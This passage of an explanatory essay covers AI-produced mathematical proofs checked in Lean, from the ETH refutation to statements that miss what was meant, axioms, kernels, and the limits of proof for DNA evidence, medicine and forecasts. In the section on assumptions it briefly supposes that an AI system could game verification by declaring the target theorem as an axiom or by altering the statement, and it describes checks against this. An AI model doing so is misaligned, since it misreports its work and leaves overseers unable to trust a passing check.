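where C is a constant. As *n* grows, log log n ÷ √(log n) shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below c × n for any c, however small. That refutes the hypothesis.

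The model found the argument on October 16 and had a Lean proof the next day, according to *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* (张, 2026). Anthropic published its own refutation. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary 18-page proof, which Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) makes two criticisms of the companies' proofs. The first, that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than its paper, is true, but the two theorems differ only in how fast the algorithm runs. Szeider read the Lean statement and found, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a slower algorithm that is still fast enough to refute the hypothesis.

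The second criticism, in the headline, treats two kinds of checking as one. Lean checked Anthropic's proof, and it doesn't matter to that check who wrote the proof. But Anthropic also used its own models to compare the Lean version with the printed paper, which Lean can't do. Models from the same company often make the same mistakes, so a person should read the statement too.

Szeider also worked out when the new algorithm becomes faster than trying every combination. The version that achieves the paper's main bound is faster only for puzzles with at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such a puzzle. The theorem is correct, but it does not mean that computers can now solve these puzzles faster in practice.

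### Whether the formal statement says what people meant

Lean proves exactly what the formal statement says, so someone has to read the statement. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement but would reject any proof of it.

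That mistake is fairly harmless, because whoever tries to prove the statement will get stuck. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous. Suppose a translator requires *n* to be greater than 2 and less than 3. No whole number qualifies, so the theorem has no cases to cover. Lean will accept a very short proof, and a reader who sees only that it passed may think it proves Fermat's theorem.

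Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code in the October release, and for about 38 of them (13%) the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never said the code covered every main theorem. Xena has no reason to think the other statements are wrong, but says someone still has to compare them with the papers.

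The same problem came up in physics. OpenAI asked a committee chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross to review its proof of the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory, which is part of the mathematics behind particle physics. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee reports that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. Checking the proof in Lean could not have revealed this weakness, because the weaker theorem was also true.

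Some statements are too long to check at a glance. A formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions and other code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries. According to Xena, the statement of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded.

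This is better evidence than it sounds, because if a faulty definition had removed a real group from the list, the list would be incomplete and no proof of its completeness would pass. But a faulty definition that added something that doesn't belong could still leave every real group on the list. The theorem would then be true but weaker than intended, and its proof could still pass.

### Assumptions and the kernel

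A formal proof may also depend on extra assumptions. An author can declare an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and an AI system pushed to finish might declare as an axiom the statement it was supposed to prove. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. AMU's *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* teaches students to use it to distinguish a full proof from one that holds only under some condition.

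An AI system could also change the statement while working on the proof. To prevent this, *Updates* (gasstationmanager, 2026) recommends keeping the theorem statements in a separate folder and checking the finished proof against them with the tools SafeVerify and Comparator. A person can then read the short file of statements and ignore the rest.

The kernel could have a fault that makes it accept a false proof. Lean has had one, and de Moura published an account of it in August 2026. But anyone can check a finished proof with a kernel written by other people, and Lean lists a public project that compares these independent checkers. If two kernels disagree about the same proof, at least one has a fault, whereas two DNA programs may give different ratios because they use different models.

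### Checking a proof without understanding it

In September 2026, Terence Tao and other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as a benchmark. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accepted that AI can now solve major problems but said solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. According to 金融界, after the October release Tao also reposted a statement from a group of mathematicians urging colleagues to stop working with OpenAI.

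The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow illustrates the difference between checking a proof and understanding it in *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026). As a graduate student in 1985, he spent many hours on a difficult handwritten proof until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present it, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition instead of the details, and Fortnow "had nothing" to offer.

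Intuition about why a theorem is true helps people see where else an idea applies, though someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true can manage without it. The simpler proofs of the ETH result supply some of that intuition. Three complexity theorists, two of whom helped propose the hypothesis, are leading a review of OpenAI's proof. They wrote in an open letter that nobody should treat their involvement as certification, and that others must be able to reconstruct, question and build on the result.

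Formalizing mathematics too hastily could also harm the libraries that everyone relies on. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalization but warn that doing it badly would probably cause "lasting damage".

### Why a likelihood ratio can't have a complete proof

Many theorems in computer science have the form "if ETH is true, then this problem is hard". Those theorems are still valid, and Lean would still accept proofs of them. But they no longer give anyone a reason to think the problem is hard, because the condition is false. (The problem may still be hard for other reasons.)

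A theorem about a likelihood ratio would have the same form. For the gun in Anderson's case, the theorem would be that the ratio is 11.5 trillion if peak heights vary and alleles drop out as TrueAllele's model assumes, and if the allele frequencies and other inputs are right. Lean could check that the number follows from these conditions, but it couldn't check whether the conditions are true.

The part that Lean could check is still valuable. In *Chun*, anyone could recalculate the final result from the printed readings, and a proof could give the same assurance about an entire DNA calculation. Trying to prove that the Alcotest's program never writes outside its memory would have exposed the flaw in its list of four places. Trying to prove that New York's FST followed its published description would have failed, because the description left out the rule for dropping loci. The laboratory would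 have had to remove the rule or publish it.

Such a proof could also make disputes over access easier to settle. A court's expert could run the checker on a locked computer and read the specification, without going through 170,000 lines of code. The expert would still have to confirm that the checked program was the one that analyzed the evidence. And because TrueAllele and STRmix sample at random, a proof that the code follows the procedure wouldn't show that a particular run was long enough. STRmix once excluded a true contributor because a run was too short.

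The conditions are facts about DNA that people have to measure. In the earlier example, the bloodstain from one person has alleles at frequencies of 0.10 and 0.05, which gives a ratio of 100. If the true frequencies are 0.12 and 0.06, the chance that a stranger has the pair is 2 × 0.12 × 0.06 = 0.0144, and the ratio is about 69. Over 15 such loci, the error makes the combined ratio about 240 times too high. Lean would accept either calculation, because each follows correctly from the frequencies it uses.

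Models of drop-out can make a much larger difference. STRmix and EuroForMix once gave ratios that differed by a factor of 50 million, mainly because they handled a missing allele differently. Even if each program came with a valid proof that it had applied its model correctly, a court would still have two conflicting ratios. Choosing between the models requires testing them on samples whose contributors are known.

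### What a proof can cover in an AI system's answer

The same line runs through the work that people ask of AI systems.

| Answer | What a proof can cover | What people must judge or measure |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem | That it follows from the axioms | Whether the statement says what was meant |
| A program | That it meets its specification for every input | Whether the specification is right, and whether the hardware behaves as assumed |
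| Medical advice | That the dose follows from the stated rule | Whether the drug helps patients like this one |
| A forecast | That the probabilities are consistent | Whether events turn out as often as forecast |

Software is closest to mathematics because a program can also come with a checkable proof. In 2025 gasstationmanager had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet write a program that searches a game for the best move, along with a proof that the program is correct. But people can misstate a specification just as they can misstate a theorem. Suppose a company wants a program to sort a list but specifies only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification, so the company also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

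Proving that a large program has no serious security hole is harder, because someone first has to define what counts as one. A proof can show that the program never writes past the end of a list, but it can't rule out an attack that nobody thought to include in the definition, such as guessing a password from how long the computer takes to reject it.

In medicine, usually only a small part of an answer can be proved. If the rule is 15 milligrams per kilogram and a child weighs 12 kilograms, the dose is 180 milligrams, and the proof checker Lean can confirm the multiplication. But the 15-milligram figure and any claim that the drug works come from trials on patients. An AI system's forecast of how a new drug will act in the body might follow logically from an incorrect model of the liver.

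A proof also can't show that a 30% chance of recession is the right forecast. One year's outcome can't show it either, since a recession could happen whether the true chance was 10% or 50%. People would need to collect many of the system's 30% forecasts and check whether about three in ten came true, which could take decades for yearly forecasts.

Many practical problems combine a long calculation with a few measured facts. An AI system that designs a bridge could prove from the standard equations for loads that the design will hold 40 tons if the steel has at least a certain strength. Engineers would still have to test samples of the steel and confirm that the equations suit the bridge, but they wouldn't have to check the calculation.
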